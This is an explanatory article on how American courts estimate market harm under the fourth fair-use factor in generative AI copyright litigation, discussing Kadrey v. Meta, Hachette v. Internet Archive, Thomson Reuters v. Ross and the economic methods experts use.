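# How courts estimate the market harm caused by generative AI

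## The prediction that fair use asks of a judge

In American copyright law, market harm is the damage that unlicensed copying does to sales of a work or to the licensing fees its owner could collect. It has become the main economic question in lawsuits over generative artificial intelligence, software that produces text, images, music and other content. Training this software involves copying large collections of existing material, much of it under copyright. Authors, artists and music companies have filed dozens of suits in the United States, according to IPWatchdog's *AI and Copyright*, a commentary from early 2026. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta usually answer with fair use, a defence that excuses some copying without permission.

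A judge who rules on fair use has to estimate what the market for the original works would look like if the developer had not copied them. Nobody can observe that market. The models are new and change every few months, and much of the harm that authors fear lies in the future. The judge therefore has to base a definite ruling on a forecast.

### The four factors

Section 107 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code lists four factors. The first is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. The second is the nature of the copied work, since a novel has stronger protection than a compilation of facts. The third is how much of the work the copier took. The fourth is the effect on the "potential market for or value of the copyrighted work". Judges weigh the factors together, without a formula, and may consider other factors.

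*Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, shows how a court can apply the first three factors in an AI case. Thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama language models on their books. Judge Vince Chhabria found the training highly "transformative", the legal term for copying that serves a new purpose. The second factor favoured the authors but mattered little. On the third, he accepted that Meta had good reason to copy whole books, since models improve with more high-quality text. He wrote that when the first factor strongly favours the defendant, a plaintiff's only real chance is to win decisively on the fourth, market harm.

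The Supreme Court has twice called the fourth fair use factor, market harm, the most important. It has also said that market harm is a matter of degree, and that the factor's weight depends on the amount of harm and on how strong each side is on the other factors. So a judge needs some idea of how large the harm is. A small loss that might otherwise defeat a fair use defense may be tolerable when the use is very transformative.

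### What counts as an effect on the market

The main authority on the fourth factor is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1994 decision in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music, Inc.* The rap group 2 Live Crew had recorded a parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" after failing to get permission, and the song's publisher, Acuff-Rose, sued. The justices had to decide which markets matter and which losses in them count.

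The relevant markets are those for the original work and for derivative works, meaning new versions such as a translation, a film or, in this case, a rap recording that is not a parody. They include markets that do not exist yet, but only those that creators of original works would in general develop or license others to develop. Without such a limit, an owner could always name a market that the copier had harmed.

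Under *Campbell*, a judge must also consider whether "unrestricted and widespread conduct of the sort engaged in by the defendant" would substantially harm the potential market. One developer's use of one novelist's books may cause her no measurable harm, but the judge has to imagine that every developer is free to do the same, indefinitely and without paying. This makes the evidence harder to interpret, because sales figures reflect only the copying that has happened so far. The forecast also depends heavily on how the judge describes the "sort" of conduct. The predicted harm is milder if the conduct is training a model that never repeats its sources than if it is any training on books.

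Some losses do not count, however large they are. The Court's example was a scathing theatre review, which, like a "lethal parody", may destroy demand for a work by persuading people that it is bad. Copyright does not protect an owner from that, but it does protect against substitution, where people take the new work in place of the old one. The Court also reasoned that authors rarely license attacks on their own work, so the copier has not taken any licensing market from them. Losses that occur because readers can get a fact without buying the book do not count either. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a report by the U.S. Copyright Office, describes an appeals court's ruling on Google's searchable database of scanned books. That court accepted that a reader who needed a single fact might find it in a search result and not buy the book, but held that copyright did not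 protect the author against that loss, since nobody owns facts.

Only some lost sales count as market harm under fair use, and an economist can't identify them from sales data alone. If a chatbot tells a reader that a biography is dull, the lost sale is irrelevant. If it supplies a date that the reader would otherwise have looked up in the biography, the lost sale is probably irrelevant too. If it supplies the biography's third chapter, or a close paraphrase of it, the lost sale counts.

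### Three theories of harm

Judge Chhabria described three ways a copyright owner might try to show that training harms the market, and most of the AI cases fit these categories.

**Direct substitution** means that people use a copy or near-copy produced by the model instead of buying the original. The National Association of Broadcasters gave the Copyright Office an example in which an AI system reproduced a local station's news stories nearly word for word. An expert can test such a claim by prompting the model and comparing its output with the original. The question is harder when a system looks up documents while answering (retrieval-augmented generation), because its summary of an article may satisfy a reader who would otherwise have paid for the article.

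**Licensing harm** is the loss of fees that developers would have paid to train on the works. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the start-up Ross had trained a legal research service on headnotes from Westlaw, a competing service owned by Thomson Reuters. Headnotes are short editorial summaries printed above court opinions. The trial court counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, and thought it irrelevant whether Thomson Reuters had ever used the data that way itself, according to a client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the judgment on 29 September 2026. Circuit Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc.* (2026) that Ross had aspired to be a direct competitor and had used the material for a highly similar purpose. Other judges reject licensing harm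 as circular, because a fee is "lost" only if the developer owed one, which is what the court has to decide.

**Market dilution**, or indirect substitution, covers competition from AI works that do not infringe anyone's copyright. The Copyright Office uses romance novels as its example: if thousands of AI-generated ones go on sale, readers will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones used to train the model. Readers may choose the AI novels for their price or because they like them, or they may never find the human-written ones. Music streaming services commonly divide a pool of money according to plays, so every play of an AI track reduces what remains for everyone else. Courts disagree about whether dilution counts as market harm. It is also the hardest of the three to measure, because no single AI book replaces a particular human-written one and the evidence therefore has to cover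 a whole genre.

### Compared with what?

Every estimate of harm compares the actual world with a hypothetical one, called the counterfactual. In AI cases, the two obvious counterfactuals are a world without the model and a world where the developer trained the model without the copyrighted works. The estimated harm can differ greatly depending on which one is used.

In an invented example, a writer of gardening books sells 700 copies a year in competition with AI-written gardening guides. She would sell 1,000 if the AI model behind the guides did not exist. If its developer had trained it only on uncopyrighted text, the guides would be slightly worse and she would sell 750.

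| Counterfactual | Copies she would sell | Loss due to the copying |
|---|---|---|
| No model exists | 1,000 | 300 |
| The developer trained the model without copyrighted books | 750 | 50 |
| The developer paid for licences to the same books | 700 | 0, plus the unpaid fee |

On the first comparison she has lost 30 percent of her sales. On the second she has lost under 7 percent of what she would have sold, and copyright offers no remedy for the other 250 copies, which she would have lost to AI anyway. The second seems closer to the statute, since the fourth factor concerns the effect of "the use", and the use in dispute is the copying. Judge Chhabria chose it in *Kadrey*. But the size of the loss then depends on a technical question, how much worse the model would be without the books. If it wrote so badly that nobody bought its guides, she would sell nearly 1,000 copies and the two comparisons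 would almost agree.

The third row is a complication because a developer that could not copy for free might buy licences and build a model as good as the real one. The writer's sales would then be no higher than they are now, and her whole loss would be the missing fee. That is licensing harm again, and the circularity objection applies to it. A judge who accepts the objection and also believes that developers would have bought licences may find no harm to count, even though the writer is worse off than if the developer had paid her.

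The estimated loss also depends on whose works one removes from the training set. Removing one author's books from a set of many thousands would hardly change the model, so each author's loss, considered separately, would be close to zero. The widespread-conduct test points towards removing all copyrighted books at once, which is what Judge Chhabria had in mind.

### Who has to prove what

Fair use is an affirmative defence, so the defendant has to establish it. The burden applies to the defence as a whole, not to each factor separately. The copyright owner may have to identify the markets at stake but, in principle, does not have to produce its own data.

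When someone commercially duplicates an entire work, a court may infer that the copies will replace the original. The Supreme Court refused to extend that inference to transformative uses, where substitution is "at least less certain". A finding that a developer's training is transformative therefore favors the developer on the first factor and prevents a presumption of market harm on the fourth.

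Many of these disputes end, or nearly end, at summary judgment, a ruling without trial. The judge asks whether a reasonable jury could find for the party opposing the motion on the evidence, not who is probably right. If a jury could, the case goes on. Because fair use mixes fact and law, a jury settles disputed facts, such as whether sales fell and why, and the judge then decides whether those facts amount to fair use. A judge's view of which questions are factual can change during a case. In *Ross*, the judge refused summary judgment on fair use in 2023 because the parties disputed the facts. He granted it in 2025 after concluding that they really disagreed about how to apply the law to those facts, as the law firm Jenner & Block recounts in *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*.

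Missing evidence can hurt either party. 2 Live Crew had filed unchallenged statements that their parody would not harm the original song, but nothing about its effect on the market for a non-parody rap version. Acuff-Rose had filed nothing on that point either. Because 2 Live Crew had to prove fair use, the Supreme Court held that the missing evidence barred summary judgment in their favour and sent the case back. In *Kadrey*, the developer filed evidence that it had caused no harm, and the plaintiffs replied with no data. Judge Chhabria applied the rule that the fourth factor then goes to the defendant, but remarked that the result might be in "significant tension with reality". So the developer bears the formal burden of proof, but it can shift the practical burden to the author by filing one respectable study.

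If a case reaches trial, the developer must prove that the disputed facts supporting its fair use defense are more likely than not to be true. If the jury finds the evidence on a fact evenly balanced, it must find against the developer on that fact. Above that threshold, a 51 percent probability has the same effect as a 99 percent one.

A more-likely-than-not test fits badly with forecasts like the ones in AI cases. Suppose the evidence suggests a 20 percent chance that AI books will take four-fifths of a genre's sales, and an 80 percent chance that they will take almost none. The expected loss is about 16 percent of sales (0.2 × 0.8), which any publisher would take seriously. But a jury that asks whether heavy losses are more likely than not has to answer no. The same evidence might well be enough to defeat the developer's motion for summary judgment, because a reasonable jury could weigh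 it differently. If the authors' lawyers had never commissioned the study that produced it, the case might end at summary judgment. The phrase "likelihood of significant market harm" in *Campbell* does not settle how to treat a small chance of a very large loss.

A developer that loses on fair use can usually keep its model running. Judge Chhabria pointed out that it will often have to pay for a licence. This makes a wrong prediction somewhat less serious, though a developer that has already copied millions of works may still face very large damages.

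### How economists enter a case

Each side hires its own experts. An expert writes a report that sets out opinions, data and methods, and the other side usually commissions a rebuttal. Before trial, the opposing lawyers question the expert under oath in a deposition and quote the answers in their briefs. The answers can matter as much as the reports. In *Kadrey* the plaintiffs' own expert conceded in a deposition that Llama would not generate any significant percentage of their books, and the judge cited this when he rejected the argument that Llama's output directly substitutes for the books.

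The method depends on the theory of harm. IPWatchdog describes statistical matching of user prompts and model outputs against the training text, comparison with licences that developers have already signed, and surveys of why people buy. A survey might find that fans buy an album for the singer's name and care little about the lyrics, in which case AI-written lyrics would be a weak substitute.

Expert testimony on market harm must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence before a jury can hear it. The party offering the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, and applies reliable methods reliably to the case. Lawyers call a challenge under the rule a *Daubert* motion, after *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court told judges to consider factors such as whether the method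 can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known error rate and its acceptance in the field. The testimony must also fit the question in dispute. If the legal question is how much the copying cost novelists, a judge could exclude even a careful estimate of their total losses from AI.

Passing this test means only that the court admits the evidence and will consider it. The court need not rely on it in its ruling, and judges often give an admitted report little weight.

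Three statistical tools come up repeatedly.

An event study compares an outcome just before and just after a dated event. An economist might take weekly sales of 500 novels for the eight weeks on either side of a model's release, adjust for the season, and look for a sudden shift. The short window makes the method credible because little else has time to change, but it would also miss the effect of a large number of competing books that build up over months or years. A release date also doesn't separate a period with AI from one without it if people were already using other models.

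A difference-in-differences study adds a comparison group. Suppose sales of romance novels, a genre exposed to AI competition, fall from 100 to 80 after some date, while sales of celebrity memoirs, a much less exposed genre, fall from 100 to 95. The drop of 5 in memoirs, perhaps due to a weak economy, is used as an estimate of what romance novels would have lost without AI, so the estimated effect of AI is the remaining 15. This assumes that sales of the two genres would have moved in parallel without AI. Researchers can check whether they did in earlier years, but can't prove that they would have in the period in question.

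The groups a study compares determine which theory of harm it can test. Comparing sales of books inside the training data with sales of books outside it might well detect direct substitution, but it would largely miss dilution. An AI-written thriller competes with every human-written thriller, including those the developer never copied, so both groups could lose a third of their sales and the difference between them would be zero.

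A diversion ratio is the share of a new product's buyers who would otherwise have bought the existing one. Economists use it mostly in merger cases, to judge how closely two firms compete. If 1,000 people buy an AI gardening guide, and 150 of them would have bought one particular human-written guide, the ratio for that guide is 15 percent and its author has lost 150 sales. Estimates come from surveys, or from what customers buy when a product is out of stock. When AI books dilute a market, the ratio for any one title may be tiny while the ratio for human-written books as a group is large, so the result again depends on whether the court considers one author or the whole genre. The ratio also measures competition from the AI guide as it exists, so someone still has to estimate how many people would have bought the worse guide that a model trained without the books would have produced.

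### Outside the United States

Predicting market harm is mainly an American problem because few other countries make an open-ended defence depend so heavily on market effect, although Israel, Singapore and South Korea have comparable provisions. British and European law mostly lists specific exceptions, and a judge decides whether the copying falls within one. British courts still consider market harm when they ask whether a permitted kind of copying was "fair dealing", and EU exceptions must not conflict with the work's normal exploitation. But the two best-known European AI rulings, both first-instance decisions from November 2025, needed no estimate of lost sales. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the photo agency dropped its claim about training during the trial, for lack of evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. The High Court in London then held that the image model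 was not itself an infringing copy, because it did not store the photographs. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, brought by the German music rights society, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs, that both the memorised text and the chatbot's output were infringing copies, and that the German exception for text and data mining did not cover them.

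## Hachette v. Internet Archive: sales data that did not persuade

The nearest precedent for economists' evidence about book sales is a dispute over library lending. The Internet Archive, the non-profit that runs the Wayback Machine, scanned printed books and lent the complete scans online for free. Four publishers (Hachette, HarperCollins, Wiley and Penguin Random House) sued it in June 2020 over 127 titles. The Archive claimed fair use and hired economists, who found no sign that its lending had reduced sales. The publishers offered no sales analysis of their own but won in both the trial court and the appeals court.

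The Archive normally lent one digital copy for each printed copy that it or a partner library owned, a practice called controlled digital lending. When the pandemic closed libraries in March 2020, it lifted this limit and let up to 10,000 people borrow the same title at once. This "National Emergency Library" ran from 24 March to 16 June. The Archive withdrew the 127 books around the time the program ended.

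The publishers already offered libraries a similar service by licensing ebooks through distributors, of which OverDrive is the largest. Each licensed copy usually goes to one reader at a time. Many licences expire after two years or 26 loans, so a library has to keep paying for a popular title. Penguin Random House alone earned about $59 million a year this way.

### What the economists measured

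The Internet Archive recruited two economists, Rasmus Jørgensen of the University of Copenhagen and Imke Reimers of Northeastern University. Reimers later co-wrote a 2026 study of AI-written books.

Both used the emergency library as a natural experiment, an abrupt change, not made for research, that researchers can study much like a planned trial. If readers had been borrowing free scans instead of paying, paid demand should have dropped when unlimited lending began and recovered when it stopped. Internet Archive (2022) presented the results when it asked for summary judgment.

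| Economist | Outcome | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jørgensen | Library loans of the disputed books through OverDrive | Second and third quarters of 2020 | Fell |
| Jørgensen | Hachette's sales of about 25 disputed titles | Second and third quarters of 2020 | Paperbacks down 21 percent, ebooks down 29 percent |
| Reimers | Amazon sales rank of print editions | Before and after the Archive first offered each book | No statistically significant change |
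| Reimers | Amazon sales rank of print editions | Before and after the emergency library opened | Improved by about 2 percent, much as in March 2019 |
| Reimers | Amazon sales rank of print editions | Before and after the Archive withdrew the books | Worsened by 1 to 2 percent |

Jørgensen used only Hachette's sales because the other publishers had supplied annual figures, which can't isolate the effect of a twelve-week event. Reimers used Amazon's rankings because they place each book relative to the others, so an industry-wide boom or slump largely cancels out. The Archive suggested that the slight worsening after June might reflect a "discovery" effect, in which people borrow a book, like it, and then buy it or recommend it.

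The publishers objected that Reimers had not accounted for season, price, reviews or the surge of interest in books about race and the election. According to the Internet Archive's *Reply Memorandum of Law* (2022), she reran her analysis with adjustments for season, price and reviews, and then without non-fiction, and reached the same conclusion. The publishers' economist, Jeffrey Prince, did no empirical analysis. Their lawyers had told him not to and had given him no data. He argued from theory that a free competing product lowers demand for the paid one. In his deposition, he said he had no empirical evidence of lost sales.

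Hachette (2022) and its co-plaintiffs took some of their best evidence from Reimers's own earlier work. In a 2016 study, she had found that sales rose by at least 14 percent on average after publishers took measures against piracy. The pirated copies were mostly scans of older printed books, much like the Archive's, and she had concluded that such scans compete most closely with ebooks and much less with print. Reimers gave five reasons why the earlier work did not carry over to the Archive. If it did, however, the losses would have appeared mainly in ebook sales, and in this case she had measured only print sales.

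### Why the reports carried little weight

In *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive*, Judge Koeltl (2023) required the publishers only to identify a market that the copying threatened, and they did so by pointing to library ebook licences. The Archive then had the burden of showing a lack of harm in that market. In his view, its figures showed at best a weak correlation between the lending and good results for the publishers in other markets, not that the lending had caused those results. Even if it had, extra print sales could not make up for lost library fees.

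The publishers had said they would try to exclude much of the experts' testimony under Rule 702 if the case went to trial. Koeltl did not decide whether the testimony was reliable enough to admit. He wrote that even if he accepted the experts' conclusions, they did not help the Archive meet its burden.

On appeal, the Second Circuit examined the methods more closely in *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive* (2024). Judge Robinson wrote that Jørgensen had compared two points in time during a period of economic upheaval, without a model to separate one cause from another. Ebook borrowing had surged during the spring lockdowns and receded as public spaces reopened. Jørgensen's graph showed that loans from both OverDrive and the Archive rose from March and fell after June.

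One of Hachette's titles shows how badly the method suited the question. Readers borrowed it 22 times from the emergency library, and its ebook sales fell by 4,614 copies after the library closed, as Hachette (2024) pointed out on appeal. If all 22 borrowers had then bought the ebook, they would have offset less than half a percent of that fall, so something else affected sales far more than the effect Jørgensen was looking for. The Archive answered that other conditions were roughly constant between adjacent quarters, which is often a reasonable assumption but a poor one for the spring and summer of 2020.

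The court's objections to Reimers's report are less convincing. It said that an Amazon rank does not necessarily track revenue, that the ranking formula is vague and reportedly open to manipulation, and that print rankings provide no information about ebooks. But it had also defined the relevant market as the books in every format, so print sales are relevant. The court discussed her choice of data but not her additional checks.

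The Archive's deeper difficulty was having to prove an absence of market harm. A result that is not statistically significant means the data cannot distinguish the effect from zero. For example, a hypothetical study might estimate no change in sales, with a margin of error of five percentage points either way. A 4 percent loss would be compatible with that estimate, so a defendant with the burden of proof would not have ruled it out. Reimers acknowledged in her deposition that she could not entirely rule out harm. The Archive replied that any effect, in either direction, was exceedingly small. That may well be true of the lending that had happened, but a judge also has to consider the effect if everyone did the same.

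### Harm without data

The appeals court found harm because libraries already paid for ebook licences and the Archive had supplied the same books without paying. It also reasoned that if the practice became widespread, consumers and libraries would have little reason to buy books they could read for free. The court called this harm "self-evident" and said that it routinely relied on such logical inferences. The Archive had made the inference easier by promoting the scheme to libraries with the line "You Don't Have to Buy it Again!" The publishers' growing ebook revenue did not count against them, because a company's revenue can grow even while it loses some fees.

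The Archive relied on a 2023 decision from another appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, about a non-profit that posted industry safety standards online after governments had written them into regulations. The organisations that sold those standards could not quantify any loss after fifteen years of free posting, which the judges found "telling". The Second Circuit distinguished that case because novels do not go out of date, whereas the free standards often had, so a builder who wanted current practice still had to buy the new edition.

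Internet Archive (2024) objected that the first ground, the missing fee, was circular because the Archive owed no fee if its lending was fair. It quoted a brief from nine library organisations and 218 librarians that called digital lending "a feature of ownership, not a substitute for licensing". The objection has some force against the first ground but much less against the second, which concerns the sales and licences that publishers would lose and does not assume that the Archive owed them anything.

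The Archive's lawyers also disputed the publishers' claim that measuring lost sales was nearly impossible. In a brief supporting the publishers, the record and film industries had cited studies attributing at least half of the fall in music revenue to file-sharing, and the Archive argued that publishers could have done similar studies for ebooks. But file-sharing was enormous, while the Archive had lent the disputed books only about 57,000 times, or some 450 loans per title. If one loan in ten had replaced a purchase, the average title would have lost 45 sales, which would be very hard to detect amid the normal variation in a book's sales. The publishers therefore had a decent excuse for not measuring their losses, and for the same reason, the Archive's failure to find an effect was weak evidence that its lending was harmless.

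The Archive argued that the emergency library had already tested the effect of widespread use, since lending was then almost unlimited. Twelve weeks of free loans might reveal whether readers stopped buying, but that was a short time to observe libraries, which set budgets annually and hold many licences that run for two years. The publishers feared that libraries would cancel licences once a court had declared the free alternative lawful, and there was no such ruling in April 2020. By the publishers' account, Reimers accepted that her results would not apply if the practice became more widespread.

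A third Archive expert, the former federal library official Susan Hildreth, argued that libraries would spend the same total either way, moving any savings to newer titles or print. If so, the publishing industry as a whole might lose little. But writers of older books would still lose income, and the fourth factor concerns the market for the copyrighted work, so her argument was at best a partial answer.

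### When the inference is sound

The inference looks sound on these facts, for reasons that would not hold in every case. The free scan contained the whole text and served the same readers. Even the Archive's lending limit, which it said made the practice fair, made the scan resemble the publishers' own product, an ebook that one person borrows at a time. Discovery would not make up for lost sales if copying were unrestricted, because a reader who found an author through a free scan could read the next book free too.

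The court's reasoning supports the direction of the effect much better than its size. The court nonetheless wrote that widespread lending would "decimate" the publishers' markets, although nobody had estimated how many readers would put up with a page-by-page scan, or how far the cost of buying and storing printed books would restrain a lender who kept to the one-to-one limit. This gap mattered little because the court found that all four factors favoured the publishers. Common sense would not be enough in a case about a highly transformative use, where the size of the loss can decide the outcome.

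A good counterfactual would have shown how the 127 books would have sold if the Archive had never lent them. A difference-in-differences study could have estimated this by comparing changes in their sales with changes in the sales of books the Archive did not lend, matched by age, genre and past sales. The pandemic would have affected both groups. Some error would remain, because free scans may also have drawn readers away from the comparison titles.

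The Archive asked for sales data on other books, and the publishers refused. At a hearing, the magistrate judge suggested that the data already produced should be enough. The publishers later criticised the Archive's experts for lacking comparison titles. According to the publishers, the Archive had voluntarily dropped its requests for further financial information in exchange for the publishers dropping some of theirs.

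A study of library spending would have addressed the main dispute more directly. By late 2021 the Archive had 62 partner libraries, and an economist could have compared their ebook spending before and after they joined with spending at similar libraries that did not join. The group was small, and libraries that join such a scheme early may differ from the rest, but the study would have examined the market that Koeltl thought decisive. Hachette and the other publishers noted that none of the Archive's three experts had analysed lost library revenue.

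### Snippets and whole books

Nine years earlier, in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the Second Circuit had also judged market harm without sales data, but reached the opposite result. The case concerned Google's searchable database of scanned books. Users saw only short snippets around their search terms, and Google limited the display so that even a persistent searcher could gather only scattered fragments, at most 16 percent of a book. The judges did not expect snippets to reduce authors' sales significantly, because a reader who wanted the book would still need to get a copy.

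Google and the Archive had both copied entire books, so the amount copied cannot explain the different outcomes. In both cases the court looked at how much of the text reached the public and whether it could replace the original for a reader. The judges felt able to decide without figures because the Archive's complete free copies plainly could replace the books, while Google's disconnected fragments plainly could not.

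Generative AI falls between these cases. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria refused to infer harm from copying because Llama could not reproduce any significant part of the plaintiffs' books. An AI-written novel may attract the same readers without containing any text from those books, so its resemblance to any one original is a poor guide to the sales it takes.

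## Thomson Reuters v. Ross: the market for training data

The publishers in *Hachette* could point to fees that libraries already paid them. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the fees at issue were those an AI developer might have paid for training data, and the parties disagreed about whether anyone was buying such data. The trial judge still counted the loss of these potential fees as market harm. In September 2026, the Third Circuit upheld his judgment in the first federal appeals ruling on AI training and fair use.

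### How Ross used the headnotes

Ross began with three computer science students at the University of Toronto who had entered a competition to find uses for IBM's Watson system. Their product took a legal question in ordinary language and returned relevant passages from about ten million court opinions, which are not under copyright. It was not generative AI because it wrote no text of its own.

Ross's software needed examples to learn which passages answer which questions. Ross asked for a licence to Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor, according to the trial opinion by Judge Stephanos Bibas (2025). Ross then bought about 25,000 training memos from LegalEase. Each memo had a question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, which the drafters labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The drafters based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes,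 and the "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw's editors had linked to the headnote.

Ross's expert reported that the questions for one batch of 2,830 headnotes closely resembled the headnotes and differed significantly from the opinions. Bibas compared the texts one by one and found copying beyond reasonable dispute for 2,243 of the headnotes.

Lawyers who used Ross never saw a headnote, so there was no direct substitution. Market dilution doesn't fit well either. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor who wrote an amicus brief in the case, pointed out that Ross's output was court opinions, which have no copyright protection (Jahner, 2026, *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*). The remaining possible harms were that Ross as a whole might take customers from Westlaw and that Thomson Reuters might lose fees for training data.

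### The two markets Judge Bibas counted

Bibas considered harm to both the original market, legal research platforms, and a potential market for data to train legal AI. He held that Ross had meant to build a substitute for Westlaw. He put the burden of proof on Ross and ruled that it had not produced enough facts to show that these markets did not exist or would not suffer. The first and fourth fair use factors favored Thomson Reuters and outweighed the second and third, which favored Ross.

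In an earlier ruling in the same case, Bibas (2023) left the fourth factor to a jury. He thought that Ross might have created a new kind of research platform, and that jurors should weigh whether protecting the creator or the copier would better serve the public, a point that the law firm Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) also describes. When he reversed himself in 2025, the gaps in the evidence about training data counted against Ross, which had to prove the absence of market harm, much as the Internet Archive had.

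Bibas did not consider how Westlaw would have fared in the first market if Ross had not copied the headnotes. He treated competition with the platform as harm to the headnotes, but lawyers subscribe to Westlaw for its whole collection, of which headnotes are one part, and the relevant loss is the one the copying caused. Jake Linford, a law professor at Florida State University who signed a different amicus brief, told Jahner that Ross did not need to copy the headnotes to make its tool. If Ross had paid lawyers to write questions directly from the opinions, it might have launched an equally good product and won the same customers. The copying would then have saved Ross some money and perhaps some months, and Westlaw would have lost little because of it. Ross did not win on that basis, and because the defendant bears the burden of proof, it would have needed evidence of how well the tool worked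 without the headnotes.

The finding about purpose has drawn criticism too. Courts have previously allowed copying as an intermediate step, for example to build a plagiarism detector or a searchable library of books. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) finds that the court did little to distinguish those cases from Ross's, beyond observing that Ross retrieved judicial opinions in response to queries much as Westlaw does.

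### The appeal

Ross's lawyer opened the argument on 11 June 2026 by asking the Third Circuit to reverse immediately under its two-month-old decision in *ASTM v. UpCodes* (Third Circuit transcript, 2026). UpCodes ran a website that posted building codes, including privately written technical standards that governments had made part of the law, and the court held that its fair use defence would probably succeed. Ross also gave its users only the law. But the law firm Sterne Kessler noted that the *UpCodes* decision had depended on the standards body's failure to prove that the site was taking its market, and thought Thomson Reuters was better placed to show concrete harm. Ross's lawyer also conceded that "at some level" Ross's and Thomson Reuters's products were the same to a user.

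Ritti and Whitford (2026) reported in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* that the judges spent much of the hearing on whether Ross had built a market substitute. Thomson Reuters claimed harm to Westlaw, to its market for training material and to its licensing income. Ross answered that no market for the training data had existed, and the judges asked whether the burden of proof should decide that point.

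The facts in the court's opinion are mostly about competition. Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw and set its prices "in line with" Westlaw's. Its executives hoped it would replace Westlaw, and some law firms did switch. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She accepted that training a program was arguably a slightly different use of the headnotes, but found it "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026).

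This is good evidence that Ross and Westlaw competed. It does not show how many subscriptions Westlaw lost, or whether the firms that switched would have stayed if Ross had written its own training questions. It also has no bearing on what headnotes would sell for as training data. According to the opinion, Thomson Reuters had used headnotes to train its own search feature, which suggests they were useful for training, but a company can find its own data useful even if there is no market for it.

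Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case, but that copyright lawyers expected to test its reasoning in such cases almost at once. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, reads the ruling more broadly in Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) takes the opposing view and calls the ruling a disservice to fair use.

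The court summarized its holding in terms of direct competition and a highly similar purpose. A judge could apply that fairly easily to a company that trains a news search service on a rival's articles, but less easily to a company that trains a general-purpose chatbot on novels and does not publish fiction. The decision also binds only the federal trial courts of Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the Virgin Islands, while most of the large generative AI cases are in California and New York.

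### The circularity objection

Competition between platforms is specific to Ross, but almost any copyright owner can claim to have lost a licensing fee for training. One objection to counting that fee as market harm is that the reasoning is circular.

1. An owner loses a fee only if the developer owed one.
2. The developer owed one only if it needed permission to train on the work.
3. It needed permission only if the training was not fair use.
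4. A judge who counts the missing fee while deciding whether the training was fair has therefore already assumed that it was not.

No defendant in a fair use case has paid for the disputed use, so if the unpaid fee always counted as market harm, the fourth factor would always favour the owner.

The standard reply comes from *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a Second Circuit case about a Texaco scientist who had copied articles from a chemistry journal for his files. By then, publishers had set up the Copyright Clearance Center, which sold companies licences to make such copies. The court held that lost licensing income counts only in "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed" markets. It added that an unpaid use is less fair when there is a ready way to pay for it than when there is none. On this view the first premise is wrong, because the loss depends on whether people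 actually trade in such permissions, which a judge can investigate. The owner also doesn't win every time, because many uses have no such market.

This answers only part of the objection. Judge Jacobs, dissenting in *Texaco*, argued that the market for photocopying licences existed only if the law required people to buy them. Because a licence costs less than a lawsuit, companies often pay for permission they may not need. If courts then treat those payments as proof of a market, buyers' caution gradually expands the uses owners can charge for.

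Defenders of *Texaco* can answer that all copyright income depends on the law. A novelist can sell her books because other people may not print them, and nobody calls it circular to count her lost sales as harm. But Congress plainly gave authors the right to sell copies, while the right to charge for AI training is in dispute. The library fees in *Hachette* were closer to ordinary sales, since libraries paid so that people could read the books.

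So the objection seems right that a missing fee alone cannot settle the question. Evidence about licensing still matters, because developers often argue that clearing rights to millions of works is impossible, and a functioning market would prove them wrong. The Copyright Office took a similar position in its 2025 report, saying that the fourth factor should count against unlicensed training where licences are available to meet developers' needs, but that there is no market to harm where the barriers to licensing are insurmountable.

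The *Texaco* test is awkward to apply to *Ross* because it is odd to say that Thomson Reuters lost a fee it had declined to accept. Ross's request for a licence shows that there was at least one willing buyer, but Thomson Reuters's refusal shows that it was not a willing seller, at least to a rival. American courts do not usually hold such a refusal against the owner. In a 1998 case about a *Seinfeld* trivia book, the Second Circuit said the law must respect an owner's choice to stay out of a market. A refusal does not necessarily count against the copier either. Authors Alliance argued in a 2025 amicus brief that being turned down for a licence cannot by itself show bad faith.

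### Why Kadrey and Bartz came out differently

In June 2025, four months after Bibas accepted harm to the market for training licences, two federal judges in California rejected it. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria held that lost licensing fees for a transformative use do not count as market harm, because otherwise the fourth factor would favour the owner in every case. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup accepted that a market for training licences might develop, but said the Copyright Act did not entitle authors to exploit it.

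They were following an established line of cases. In 2006 the Second Circuit ruled on a history of the Grateful Dead that reproduced old concert posters at a small size. The publisher had paid to use other images in the book. The court still refused to count the unpaid fee for the posters as market harm, because the use was transformative and paying some owners did not prove that the publisher needed permission from all of them.

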